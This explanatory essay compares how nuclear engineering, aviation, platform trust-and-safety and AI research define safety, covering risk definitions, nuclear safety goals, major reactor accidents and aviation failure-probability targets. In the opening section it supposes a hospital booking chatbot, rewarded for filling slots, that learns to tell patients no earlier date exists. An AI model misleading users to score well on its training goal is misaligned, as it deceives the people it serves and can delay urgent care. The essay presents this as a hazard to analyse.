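# What "safety" means in nuclear power, aviation, online platforms and AI

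## What it takes to call something safe

Several professions use the word "safety" for the work of keeping people from harm. Nuclear engineers use it for preventing accidents that release radioactive material, and aviation engineers use it for designing, certifying and operating aircraft that do not crash. At online platforms, "trust and safety" teams write and enforce rules about what users may post and do. In artificial intelligence, safety includes, among other things, research on systems that might act against the wishes of the people who build or use them. AI developers have borrowed methods and vocabulary from the older fields, but each field means something different by "safety", and a system that passes in one can fail in another.

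Suppose a hospital adds a chatbot to its booking system. The chatbot runs on a large language model, software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce replies. Patients type in what is wrong and when they are free, and the chatbot picks a clinic and books an appointment. An aviation engineer would ask how often someone with chest pain ends up in a routine slot three weeks away, how bad the result could be, and who would catch the mistake. A platform moderator would read the conversations to check whether the chatbot ever insults a patient or explains how to take an overdose. If it never breaks such a rule, it passes, regardless of which appointments it books. An alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend, would ask what the training rewarded. A chatbot rewarded for filling slots may have learned to tell patients that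 no earlier date exists. The researcher would call that unsafe even in a month when every patient happened to see a doctor in time.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The aviation engineer's questions use an agreed vocabulary. The most general version is in Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for the committees that write technical standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a system with many parts, it helps to think of a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. At the hospital, an urgent case in the routine queue is a hazard. It may not lead to harm, because the patient may ring again or a nurse may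 notice the entry.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends in turn on how many people meet the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and what chance anyone has of avoiding or limiting the damage. Some invented figures show how the pieces fit. The chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year, and in one of every 500 the patient has urgent symptoms. It puts one in 20 of those patients in the routine queue, and a nurse who checks the queue misses one in 10 of the errors:

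100,000 × 1/500 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1

One patient a year waits who should not have waited. How bad that is (a worse recovery, a death) is the severity.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) gives the technical meaning of risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several other technical uses, in which "risk" means the unwanted event itself, its cause, or its probability alone. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people is exactly as bad as one certain death. Guide 51 leaves open how likelihood and severity are combined, so a standards committee may treat the large accident as worse.

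Some hazards may also have no meaningful probability, and Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers design for safety partly to cope with them. The one-in-20 figure for a newly installed chatbot could well describe such a hazard. Citing the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, Mitcham writes in the encyclopedia entry *Risk and Safety* that risk assessments of complex technologies with little data are usually wrong by four to six orders of magnitude, with most predictions too low. He thinks people hardly need an assessment for something like car accidents, where statistics are plentiful.

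ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Designers are to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", then each hazard over the product's whole life. They estimate the risk and, if it is not tolerable, reduce it until it is. They consider remedies in a fixed order, starting with design changes that remove the hazard, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for the user, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. A hospital that followed this order would first consider limiting the chatbot to booking routine follow-ups. The nurse who checks the queue is a guard. A banner that tells patients with chest pain to call an ambulance is information, and the hospital could not use it to excuse the lack of a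 safer design or a guard.

### The wording of the definition

Guide 51 defines safety using these terms. The older of its two best-known wordings is "freedom from unacceptable risk". The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), took a slightly longer version from another ISO/IEC guide of 1986, and the second, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), shortened it. The other wording, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", dates from 2014.

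| Edition of Guide 51 | Definition of safety | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | Physical injury; damage to health or property |
| Second, 1999 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | The same, plus damage to the environment |
| Third, 2014 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | The same, but "injury" without "physical" |

The new definition of "safety" changed little, since a note in the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The change to the definition of "harm" may matter more. When ISO (2008) proposed a revision, its consumer committee had already asked national members whether to make that definition more general by dropping the word "physical", and the 2014 text drops it. Both wordings of "safety" remain in use. In Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, *safety* (2023) has "not tolerable",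 while another entry for the same term keeps "unacceptable". Habli's definition for AI, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", adds a few words to the 1990 wording. The 2014 edition is current, though ISO/IEC began a periodic review of it in October 2024.

Under any of these wordings, a safe thing still carries some risk. In 2014 ISO/IEC said it was a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and advised committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that readers wouldn't take "safety" as a guarantee. They also asked for the tolerable level of risk to be reviewed whenever new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable. An unchanged product can therefore stop counting as safe once a better alternative becomes affordable.

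One passage in the 2014 edition, which fits awkwardly with the rest, describes "safe" as the state of being protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A chatbot with a serious flaw that nobody has noticed would be safe by that description but unsafe by the formal definition a page earlier. The difference rarely matters for a helmet, but it matters a good deal for a technology whose faults are still being discovered.

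### Measuring risk and judging safety

Whether a risk is tolerable depends on a society's values, so it cannot be measured. This is the central point of William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a study under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences. His definition, which Mitcham quotes, is "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Measuring a risk is empirical work, such as counting misplaced patients or estimating how many there will be. Deciding whether the risk is acceptable is a value judgement. If the hospital's records showed that one patient a year waits too long, someone would still have to judge whether one is too many. *Public safety*, Davis's (1976) editorial on the book in the magazine *Physics Today*, goes further and argues that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety at all. They can estimate the risk, and the public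 or its representatives must then decide whether it is acceptable.

The introduction to the 1990 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 makes the same distinction without mentioning Lowrance. It describes evaluating risk as "an empirical scientific activity" and links judging safety to the social, economic and educational background of the society concerned.

Critics have objected to both halves of Lowrance's definition, the judgement and the acceptable risk. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued in 1983 that the judgement has to be an informed one, because people can accept a risk they do not understand. This amends the definition more than it rejects it, and the amendment is clearly needed for a patient who does not know that software chose the appointment. Langdon Winner's 1986 objection is more fundamental. He argued that efforts to promote safety used to have a plain goal, eliminating particular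 dangers at work or to health, but that once the goal is acceptable risk, it fades into weighing and comparing matters on which no simple consensus exists. A hospital as a whole cannot reach zero risk, as the stock reply to Winner points out, but many single hazards can be eliminated, which is why Guide 51 puts design changes ahead of guards and warnings. Winner's objection still applies wherever someone who could remove a hazard asks for another comparison first.

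The empirical half is less clear-cut than Lowrance's scheme suggests. In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) borrow an example from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell steeply, while deaths per employee rose slightly. Someone who needs a given amount of coal will say that the mines became safer, but a union leader can use the same records to deny it. Similarly, in the invented hospital example, one patient a year is one in 100,000 conversations, which sounds negligible, but also one in 200 of the patients with urgent symptoms, which does not. The wording of a single statistic can also change people's choices. In an experiment that Kunreuther and Slovic describe, subjects imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18% when the researchers gave the statistics as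 chances of surviving, and by 44% when they gave the same statistics as chances of dying. Physicians were as susceptible as everyone else.

Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that there is no such thing as "real" or "objective" risk, and that the public should take part in the assessment as well as in the decision. The first conclusion goes further than the coal example supports, since deaths per ton did fall, for owners and miners alike. The second is harder to reject, because choosing the denominator is already a value judgement, usually made before anyone outside the assessment has seen a number. Lowrance's distinction still separates two tasks, but it is a poor guide to who should take part in each. Habli similarly argues that whether an AI system's risk is acceptable is a social question, and that the people the system affects, or representatives they trust, need a real part in answering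 it.

### Reliability and security

Reliability and safety are different properties, although engineers often want both. A reliable system does what its specification requires, every time, for as long as it should. Suppose a hospital's booking chatbot never goes down and always books the clinic the patient names, as the hospital specified. A man with chest pain believes he has pulled a muscle and asks for a physiotherapist, so the chatbot books him an appointment in three weeks. The chatbot has met its specification, but the man is in danger. Software that crashes in one conversation out of ten, and puts the patient through to a receptionist whenever it does, is unreliable but may well be safe.

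The second case holds only while a receptionist is free to answer. At a hospital without a staffed desk, the same crashes would leave urgent patients with nobody to talk to. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, stress that safety depends on the setting in which a system operates. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and hand over to someone else, so a loss of function can itself be a hazard, and reliability becomes a large part of safety. The 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 says that quality, a broader idea than reliability, "is not a synonym for safety", but that a standard may still need quality requirements so that products consistently meet the safety requirements.

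Security, unlike safety, assumes an opponent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message sent over a network. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the text by a public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals the error. This works only because noise is unintentional. An attacker can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a message authentication code, whose calculation also requires a secret key that the attacker does not have.

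Lin and colleagues assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical AI system can keep its data secure while its biases make it unsafe for some patients. Habli draws nearly the same line, with malice as the test. Intent alone is not enough to distinguish the two, since a surgeon cuts a patient intentionally but without malice. Safety and security also affect each other, because an attacker who takes over a car can crash it.

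Some misuse can be classed as either a safety or a security problem. A patient who has learned that typing "chest pain" brings an earlier appointment, and does so for a sore knee, is deliberately deceiving the system and pushing sicker people back. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security concern. Under Guide 51, the same behaviour looks like reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, and the designer must allow for it as a matter of safety. The hospital has to deal with the patient either way, and the danger is that its safety engineers and security staff each leave the job to the other.

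### Five questions

People can agree on all of these terms and still disagree about whether the chatbot is safe, because the definitions leave five questions for each field to answer.

1. Which harms count? A late diagnosis, a humiliating reply and a queue that favours patients who write fluent English are all bad outcomes, and a field has to settle which of them are its business. Fearnley and Habli take harm to health, property and the environment as the engineering baseline, from which, they argue, AI research has since moved a long way.
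2. What causes them? The candidates include a broken part, a careless or hostile user, parts that each work as designed and go wrong in combination, and an aim that a model picked up in training.
3. What is judged? It could be a single reply, the language model on its own, or the whole booking service with its nurses, its schedule and its telephone line.
4. Who sets the acceptable level of risk? The developer, the hospital, a regulator, a legislature and the patients all have some claim to.
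5. What evidence is required? Someone might offer a calculation, a set of test results, a count of rule-breaking messages, a written argument or years of service without an accident, and for a system that went live last week the last of these does not exist.

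## Nuclear power: acceptable risk as a number, 1950s to 2026

Nuclear regulators have gone further than most in putting a number on acceptable risk, though US regulators did not do so until 1986. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required only "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase, and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the civilian programme, to decide what it meant in practice.

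### A fixed list of accidents

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told Congress that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents improbable enough, and containing the consequences of any that still happened. The agency could not calculate how likely such accidents were. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers instead chose a set of severe hypothetical accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and designed the plant to survive them.

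One such accident was a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so without water it can melt within hours. The designer had to show that emergency pumps would replace the lost water and that the containment, a sealed building around the reactor, would hold in the steam. Engineers call this approach deterministic because they assume that the accident happens and check whether the plant can handle it. A plant counted as safe if it could handle every accident on the list, and nobody estimated the risk from accidents that were not on it.

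Some people already wanted safety criteria to include accident frequencies. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested a criterion that tied the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it released. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's independent expert panel, proposed a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The committee used "serious" to mean about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

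### How safe is safe enough?

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on commercial reactors, tried to work out what level of risk was acceptable from the risks people already faced. In a 1969 article in *Science* he concluded that, for the same benefit, people put up with roughly a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them, such as a power station. Past behaviour is weak evidence of consent, though, since people may have lived with a risk because nobody told them about it.

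According to Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Starr's writing of the 1970s also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day that the same person is disabled counts for more, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On a societal scale, only the total counts, so the two cases are about equally bad. Risk analysts now use the terms more narrowly. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. A reactor beside a city might add almost nothing to any one resident's risk and still be able to kill thousands. In Starr's view, democracies weigh harm on both scales, and a technologist's job is only to estimate it.

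*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed an upper limit on risk and a much lower design target. The upper limit was about 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) deaths per person per year, the level of everyday risk that people normally accept. The design target was 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million). Both figures could only be estimates, and the gap between them was the margin for error.

His abstract also gives the design target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is a risk of 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻⁸. Khlaaf and Myers West quote both figures unchanged, as does the NRC's history, but the error dates from 1981. Starr described the target as about one-hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards, which analysts usually put near one in a million a year for Americans. A hundredth of that is 10⁻⁸, so the 0.1 is probably the error.

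Starr expected owners to do much of the work of making plants safe themselves, because a melted core ruins an expensive plant. He thought the regulator had to require measures that protect the neighbours but not the investment, such as a containment structure and a remote site, and to check that owners acted in their own interest. He also wanted the people living nearby, who carry most of the risk, to receive some benefit in return.

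### Calculating how often a core melts

These limits were of little use without an estimate of how often a reactor would melt down. The first full attempt at one was the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975, better known as WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. There were no meltdowns at large power stations to count, so the study used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a rare accident into events common enough to have statistics, such as pump and valve failures.

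An event tree starts with something going wrong, then branches at each safety system in turn according to whether it works or fails. In this invented example, a pipe breaks 1,000 times in a million reactor-years. Emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment fails in one meltdown in 10.

| Does emergency cooling work? | Does the containment hold? | Result | Times per million reactor-years |
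|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | No core damage | 1,000 × 99/100 = 990 |
| No | Yes | The core melts, little escapes | 1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 = 9 |
| No | No | The core melts, large release | 1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 |

This kind of break therefore causes ten meltdowns per million reactor-years. A full assessment uses a separate tree for every event that might start an accident, including fires and power cuts. The core damage frequency is the sum of the meltdown rates from all the trees.

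The one-in-100 figure comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which traces a failure of the cooling system back to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose the system has two pumps but needs only one, and each pump fails one time in 10. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 of the time.

WASH-1400 covered two American plants and estimated that a meltdown would occur about once per 20,000 reactor-years and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its summary for the public compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites, which hurt the study's reputation. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979.

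Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor. About half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactive material. The sociologist Charles Perrow later made the accident a leading example of failures that combine in ways nobody foresees. Designers had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident revived a method that the NRC had just been distancing itself from.

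After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and extended its use of resident inspectors. Utilities set up a body to review one another's plants. Two official inquiries also told the NRC to explain its philosophy of safety, and it began work on a numerical safety goal.

### The 1986 safety goals

The ACRS sent the NRC a first set of trial goals in October 1980. The goals gave large accidents extra weight through a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. Applied as an exponent to the number of deaths, this makes one accident that kills 1,000 people at once count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. The committee also compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and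 a goal of fewer than two.

After drafts in 1982 and 1983, the NRC adopted a simpler policy in August 1986. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity. The agency took 0.1% as its measure of both. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the limit works out as:

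5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000

That is one death a year for every two million people living that close. A parallel goal applies the 0.1% limit to cancer deaths among people within 10 miles. About two in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so the limit is two in a million. The limit on prompt deaths is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound and 50 times looser than his design target of 10⁻⁸.

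The 0.1% figure is a judgement. The NRC thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant.

A neighbour's risk is hard to calculate because it depends on the weather and evacuation as well as the reactor. Both drafts had therefore included a simpler test, that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. An industry group had proposed the same figure, reasoning that an accident like Three Mile Island would then recur only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected to be operating. The final policy left the test out, but in 1990 the NRC brought the figure back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for core damage. For new designs, it also accepted a one-in-10 chance that the containment fails after a meltdown.

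The core damage figure is consistent with the 0.1% goal, although it did not originally come from it. One meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years and one containment failure in 10 meltdowns give one large release in 100,000 reactor-years. A neighbour's risk then stays below five in 10 million as long as a large release kills that neighbour no more than one time in 20. The chance of death is limited because the wind carries radioactive material in only some directions and people can often leave in time. The ACRS concluded in 1993 that the simpler core damage and containment figures were an adequate substitute for the health goals.

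The goals cover only deaths. The final policy has no goal for contaminated land or lost property, and the 1983 draft left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. The goals also do not determine whether a particular plant gets a licence. The NRC treats them as guidance on how much its rules should require, and presumes that a plant that follows those rules provides adequate protection.

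### Chernobyl and safety culture

The goals also include no measure of how well people run a plant. In 1987 the ACRS asked for a separate objective on operation, though it admitted that nobody had yet developed one. The NRC replied in 1990 that good operation was vital but could not be quantified like the other objectives.

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was running down could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had disabled several safety systems. The reactor's power surged and it exploded, killing about 30 people within months. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year. In 1991 it defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals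 that ensure safety gets the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else.

At first the group mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 it revised that view, partly because the control rods, which are supposed to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power under some conditions as they went in. Soviet specialists had known about this since 1983 but had not properly warned the operators. From then on, a failure of safety culture could lie with the designers and the regulator as much as with the operators. Safety culture covers causes that an event tree misses, but inspectors can't assign it a frequency.

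### ALARA and ALARP

An operator who meets a fixed limit has no reason to do better. Since the 1970s, US radiation protection has dealt with this through ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). A worker may receive up to 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm) a year, but the employer must keep doses as far below that limit as is reasonable. The rule rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

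Whether a protective measure is reasonable depends on its cost. Suppose a shield would spare 20 plant workers one rem each, or 20 person-rem in total. At $1,000 per person-rem, a price the NRC used in the 1980s, the shield is worth $20,000. The employer should buy it for $15,000 but may refuse it at $50,000.

British law uses ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which favours safety more strongly. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A British operator might well have to buy the more expensive shield, and would defend a refusal in a written safety case. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive, then the regulator, added figures to the principle. It regarded a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below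 one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two was tolerable only if the operator had made it as low as reasonably practicable. The regulator stressed that tolerating a risk does not mean accepting it, a distinction that ISO/IEC's Guide 51 does not make.

### Defence in depth and Fukushima

Estimates can be wrong, so nuclear engineers also rely on defence in depth. The most visible part is a series of physical barriers. As the NRC describes them, sealed metal cladding holds the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system surrounds the cladding, and the containment encloses both. In 1996 the IAEA's advisory group set out the wider idea as five levels:

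1. Cautious design and good construction and operation prevent faults.
2. Control and monitoring systems catch a fault before it becomes an accident.
3. Emergency systems, such as back-up cooling, keep an accident within what the designers planned for.
4. If the accident goes beyond that, further equipment and procedures limit the damage to the core and protect the containment.
5. Evacuation and other measures outside the plant protect people from a release.

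The levels multiply one another's protection only if they fail independently. The two pumps in the earlier example fail together one time in 100. If they share a power supply that fails one time in 20, the plant loses its cooling at least five times as often, and a third pump on the same supply would hardly help. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

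On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded the plant, whose owner had prepared for less than 6. The water was the shared cause of failure, knocking out most of the emergency generators and switchboards and some of the batteries. Cooling, instruments and the controls for venting the containment all needed power, so the third and fourth levels failed together, and three cores melted.

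Regulators responded to Fukushima by asking for equipment that a single flood or earthquake could not disable. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep protected portable pumps and generators, and the European Union ran "stress tests" on its reactors. Japan replaced its regulator, which a parliamentary inquiry had found too close to the industry. About 150,000 people left their homes because of the accident, but radiation killed nobody promptly, so the limit on prompt deaths in the American safety goals barely reflects the harm it caused.

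### Estimates and experience

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents at large power stations have destroyed five cores in that time, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That makes one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one core per 4,000. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, estimates for American plants are typically around one core damage event per 100,000 reactor-years.

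Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the estimates and the worldwide accident record. If every reactor had run the estimated risk of one in 100,000 a year, the probability of three or more accidents by now would be about one in 900. At the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, it would be about one in three.

Defenders of the estimates object to pooling the world's reactors, because no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design and American plants changed a great deal after 1979. American plants have had no meltdown since then, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even at a rate of one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, only 0.4 meltdowns would be expected in 4,000.

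Critics think the estimates leave too much out. Well before Fukushima, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that risk assessments assumed plants always complied with safety requirements, although the industry reported more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assumed that ageing did no damage, that pressure vessels never failed, and that workers were far more careful than experience showed. Critics also distrust the argument that improvements have made plants safer, because the industry can fix the cause of the last accident and restart its count of accidents from zero.

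The critics are right about the historical average, but three accidents are too few to show how safe a particular plant is today. The estimates are more useful for finding a plant's weakest points than for predicting the next meltdown. In 1990, the NRC similarly found the results too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

### Safety, security and safeguards

Everything so far concerns accidents. The IAEA uses "nuclear safety" for preventing them and limiting their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment do not face undue radiation risks. "Nuclear security" means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. "Safeguards" are the inspections, seals and accounts with which the IAEA verifies that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards inspectors have to consider that the country's government may be deceiving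 them, because a reactor with no accidents or thefts can still be secretly making plutonium for a bomb.

The same equipment may serve both safety and security. A thick containment structure, for example, contains radioactive material and keeps attackers out. The two purposes can also conflict, as when a door locked for security traps a worker in a fire.

### The American reform of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The order's goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

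In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Facilities would instead take specified steps as doses approached the limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said that the proposal, if it became final, would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. In September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the NRC's final rule.

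The NRC argues that ALARA allows "excessive subjectivity", which makes operators too cautious about very low doses and inspectors inconsistent. "We're just removing the ambiguity," its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, adding that the dose limits would not change. But the proposal would loosen how they apply. Workers could exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension if they stayed within multi-year limits, and the NRC could allow case-by-case variances from the limits for the public. The agency expects the proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for an industry that is supposed to quadruple in size, but says it could not quantify every benefit.

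The main worry about the change is that doses will rise gradually towards the limits once nobody has to keep them lower. The NRC expects the remaining rules and the industry's habits to prevent this. Writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Greenwald (2026) accepts in *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* that the rules may change, but wants any change to rest on the best available science and keep the public's trust.

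Licensing changed faster. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. Supporters such as the Heritage Foundation and the reactor company Valar Atomics called the old process slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* data. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that applicants would bypass independent civilian review, partly because some military data is secret. The NRC replied that it would still review each application itself. It now has fewer staff to do this. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks".

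A rule of 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. Two weeks later the NRC narrowed the work of the ACRS, the committee that had drafted the first safety goals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer regularly review safety research or have the power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, which was due to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrived. By late November 2026, the reform had changed how the NRC reviews reactors more than it had changed the level of risk the NRC accepts.

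The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, blames part of this on AI. Its *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' demand for electricity and talk of a race against China have become a reason to weaken nuclear safety standards. The NRC's ALARA proposal provides some evidence for this, since it lists global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the reasons for urgency. But ALARA has had critics inside and outside the nuclear community since the 1970s, as the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* notes. Demand from AI therefore explains the proposal's timing better than its content. Whether the new standard is weaker in practice will depend on how workers' doses change once ALARA is gone.

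## Aviation: certifying a design and learning from each accident, 1940s to 2026

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them, but airliners crashed often enough in the twentieth century for regulators to learn from the accident record. They used it to decide how rare a dangerous failure should be in a new design and to correct designs already flying.

### Approving a design

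Airliners need a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory that builds them, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The United States has issued type certificates since 1927. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), obliges countries to accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

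A type certificate applies only within stated limits, such as maximum weights, speeds and altitudes. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the manufacturer has to show that a disastrous failure is not expected in an aircraft built, flown and maintained as approved. The FAA therefore judges a design together with the way it is used. A manufacturer that later changes the design can apply to amend the existing certificate. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, flew under an amended version of a certificate that the FAA first issued in 1967.

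Early certification relied on detailed rules and on the fail-safe principle, which is still in force. Engineers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft would survive. The principle became harder to apply as designers gave more critical functions to systems that affect one another. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), the agency's first guidance on the subject, warned that conventional analysis, tests and historical data were in some cases no longer enough to judge a failure's effects responsibly. The FAA added numerical probabilities to support that judgement.

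### Deriving one in a billion

The numbers came from Concorde. In the 1960s British airworthiness authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems such as hydraulics and flight controls. According to the FAA, they reasoned that systems should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours:

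1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

Checking every hazard on an aircraft against that total proved impractical. The authorities assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 "failure conditions" that could destroy it, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

That is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which regulators still use as the limit for each catastrophic failure condition.

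The inputs were rough. *AMJ 25.1309*, the guidance that European authorities used, also gives one serious accident per million hours, but Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* gives about four per million hours in the 1970s, from all causes. The target merely kept new systems from being worse than old ones by the British and European figures, but was a fourfold improvement by Vertical's. The figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption that made the arithmetic manageable.

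Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. Engineers first work out how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, then use those effects to assign a severity class, which determines the permitted probability.

| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
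| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

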